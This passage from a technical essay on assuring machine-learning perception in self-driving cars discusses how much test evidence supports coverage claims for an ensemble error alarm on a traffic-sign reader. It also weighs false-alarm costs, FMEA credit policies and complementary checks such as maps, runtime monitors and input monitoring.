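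Overall coverage changes with the conditions too. If a muddy winter tripled the errors on dirty signs, the acting network would make 280 errors and the alarm would flag 114, a coverage of 41%, even with the same networks and threshold. Zhao and colleagues point out that evidence from testing or use normally assumes a constant operational profile, meaning that each kind of input keeps coming up as often as before. To recalculate overall coverage for a new profile, an analyst needs separate coverage figures for each cause.

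An analyst can look for such causes by checking what the 90 missed errors have in common. But a group chosen because the alarm missed its members will have low coverage by construction, so the analyst should define the group by its cause, here dirt on the sign, and measure coverage again on new dirty signs.

### The evidence behind a coverage claim

The calculation for a system that passes every test also works for an alarm that flags every error. To claim coverage of at least *c* with 95% confidence, the tester needs *n* flagged errors without a miss, where $c^n \le 0.05$. For 99% coverage, the result is 299 errors. If the alarm misses any, the tester needs more:

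| Coverage to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 errors | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A network that is wrong on 2% of signs has to be tested on about 15,000 signs to produce the required 299 errors. Errors on dirty signs are rarer, at 0.4% of all signs, so collecting 299 of them takes about 75,000 labelled signs. The low and medium coverage levels need far fewer errors, and a claim of 60% coverage takes as few as six if the alarm flags them all.

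Several errors on one sign count as little more than one error, just as neighbouring images from one drive count as little more than one image. Hawkins's example requirement is that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, but the evidence for coverage has to come from separate signs.

Zhao and colleagues describe a way to use evidence from development as well. An assessor states a partial prior belief about a failure rate, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. The same method works for the rate at which an alarm misses errors. If an analyst is 80% sure before any test that the alarm misses at most 0.1% of errors, 173 errors flagged without a miss are enough for 95% confidence in 99% coverage. An analyst who is only 50% sure needs 326, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the number below the 299 in the table,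 although the two kinds of confidence are not strictly comparable. The experiments on networks that differ only in their seeds do not justify being 80% sure that the alarm misses so few errors.

### Why the usual test set is not enough

Developers usually collect one large set of labelled images, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test images then lack whatever the training images lack. If nobody photographed dirty signs, the test contains no errors on dirty signs, and in the worked example the measured coverage would be 67.5%. Such a test also hides consistent labelling mistakes.

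In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the data for the final verification. They add images at the extremes of rain, fog and glare, and combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. An analyst could likewise photograph several hundred dirty signs and collect enough errors far sooner than by collecting them in ordinary driving. The staged photographs give the coverage for dirty signs if the dirt looks real. They do not show how often dirty signs occur, so the occurrence rating still has to come from normal driving data.

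If the operator checks only the inputs that set off the alarm, data from use make the coverage seem to be 100%, because every error found that way is a flagged error. Labeling a random sample of the inputs without an alarm fixes this. If the alarm in the worked example also goes off on 300 signs that the acting network reads correctly, 9,590 signs remain without an alarm. The acting network misreads 90 of these, so a reviewer would find about one error per 107 signs checked.

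Retraining can make a coverage figure obsolete. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic, then retrained it on twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test items rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 items wrong that it had previously got right. Those 784 are under 0.5% of the test items, as the researchers stress, but nearly half of the roughly 1,700 errors that remained, so coverage measured before the retraining would have given little information about many of the remaining errors.

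In their driving example, a network that recognises objects may happen to cover for a weakness of the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light. After retraining, the network could be better on average but no longer cover for the lidar in those cases. The researchers did not study whether this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to measure coverage again after every retraining.

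### The cost of false alarms

In the worked example, the alarm goes off 410 times, and 110 of those alarms (27%) mark real errors. A car that passes 50 signs an hour would have about 1.5 false alarms an hour. That may be tolerable if the car responds by keeping the lower of two possible speed limits, but not if it stops.

False alarms can be dangerous. Hawkins notes that a car that stops for a stop sign that isn't there could cause a rear-end collision, or lead other drivers to overtake suddenly. Bloomfield and colleagues' self-driving golf cart sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single braking instruction brought it to a complete halt before it could accelerate again. They proposed that the cart react only after several braking signals in a row. This reduces false alarms, but it delays the response to real alarms and ignores those that last only one frame.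 An FMEA should therefore have a row for unnecessary stops, with its own severity and occurrence.

In Doran and Reif's experiment, catching two more errors required the system to withhold its answer on 112 more images. When a second convolutional network checked the first, 21 errors went undetected and the system withheld its answer on 46 images. When a fully connected network checked it instead, 19 errors went undetected and the system withheld its answer on 158 images.

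### Three policies on credit

Engineers could defend at least three policies for rating an ensemble alarm. The strictest is to give no credit until someone has measured the alarm's coverage for the failure mode in question. This follows Littlewood's advice to be conservative about particular systems that have not been measured. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov similarly advise developers of self-driving vehicles not to assume that failures are independent, and to base their estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

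Errors are hard to collect for rare failure modes, so this policy can give a detection rating of 10 to an alarm that would help in practice. A team might then see little point in building the alarm. But the evidence needed grows with the credit claimed, and a few dozen errors can be enough for low or even medium credit.

A more generous policy gives partial credit wherever tests have shown that disagreement rises. Shet and colleagues found higher disagreement on blurred brain scans, and Tangsali and colleagues found it on cars with an unfamiliar shape. Supporters of this policy can argue that a detection rating of 10 is inaccurate when the alarm responds to the condition, and that it diverts effort from failure modes that nothing detects.

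But an increase in average disagreement doesn't show how many errors the ensemble would catch or how often it would raise false alarms. On the unfamiliar cars, disagreement rose much less than the error did. The increase is a good reason to set a fixed disagreement threshold and count the errors it flags. A score based on that count would then replace the partial credit.

The remaining policy gives credit only to channels that differ in their training data or sensors. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) recommends using different sensor technologies, software and control methods to make common cause failures less likely. Bloomfield and colleagues' advice includes using sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, and different training sets, architectures and development tools. These differences remove some common causes of failure that changing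 the random seed cannot. An assessor can also check them in the design documents without waiting for rare errors to occur.

As a rule for credit, this policy is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Doran and Reif trained their networks on the same images, yet the convolutional one caught 88% of the fully connected one's errors, so zero credit would be wrong. But networks trained on random halves of the same collection still shared most of their errors. Even a different sensor may fail where the system needs it. The golf cart's lidar was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests it sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly.

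Measurement is the only one of these policies that produces a number for the worksheet. Differences in data and sensors still help designers decide which combinations to measure. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that designers deliberately build in differences and also measure how correlated the failures remain. They report that a second, separately written version of conventional software reduces the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. That corresponds to coverage of at least 90% to 99%, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to networks whose measured coverage is close to 50%.

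### Measures against the errors all members share

More members trained in the same way would not help with the dirty signs. The analyst has to either add something that does not fail because of dirt or keep the car away from dirty signs.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a high level of safety requires some form of trusted checker. One candidate is a checker that does not learn from data. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks a running AI system against formal specifications of acceptable behaviour, and presents it as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262. For the sign reader, a rule might reject any limit above 50 in a built-up area. It would catch a dirty 30 sign misread as 80, even if the rule's author had never considered dirt, but it would miss the same sign misread as 50.

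Simple knowledge about the world, such as the fact that beds do not belong on roads, can expose surprising errors and needs no training data. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart with a car printed on a panel, the object detector often reported a bed. They suggested ignoring the "bed" output and using the next-ranked label, which was often "car".

The sign reader could also compare its answer with a digital map of speed limits. If the map is correct for 90% of signs, whether or not the network misreads them, the comparison would flag about 90% of the errors that the ensemble missed, even if every wrong map entry matched the network's wrong limit. In that worst case, the undetected errors would fall from 90 to about 9, and among the dirty signs from 38 to about 4. The comparison would also raise false alarms at many of the signs for which the map is out of date. The map needs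 a dependent failure analysis too, because if its makers collected the limits with cars that used the same sign reader, it may contain the same wrong 80s.

Zhao and colleagues also mention the simplex architecture, in which a simpler classifier takes over when the main one has low confidence. Engineers can make the simpler classifier small enough to verify formally. But it doesn't take over during a common-mode confident error, because the main classifier's confidence stays high. Running the simpler classifier on every input and comparing the answers would avoid this problem but would cause more false alarms.

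Input monitoring checks the data before they reach the networks. In Hawkins's example, a preprocessing step may reject images that are too dark, too noisy, or show damage to the camera, and the car can then go to a safe state. Such a check catches causes that someone has listed in advance. It would probably accept a sharp, well-lit photograph of a dirty sign.

Altering the input is another possible check. Doran and Reif rotated the 11 images of an 8 that one of their networks had misread, each through a full circle. At about 340 degrees, the network read ten of them correctly. A system could flag any image whose label changes when it is rotated slightly. But 11 images of one digit are limited evidence, and the results of *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* suggest that such checks work worst on the errors that models share.

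The last option is to restrict where the system operates. Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins restates it, developers must report any part of the input space in which the AI system does not meet its safety requirements, so that the designers of the surrounding system can respond. For the sign reader, they might allow automatic speed control only on roads whose signs the authorities clean regularly, and switch it off after heavy snow or mud. This lowers the occurrence rating for dirty signs in the worksheet but leaves the detection rating at 10. The restriction depends on the car or its driver recognising the excluded conditions, which needs its own row in the FMEA.
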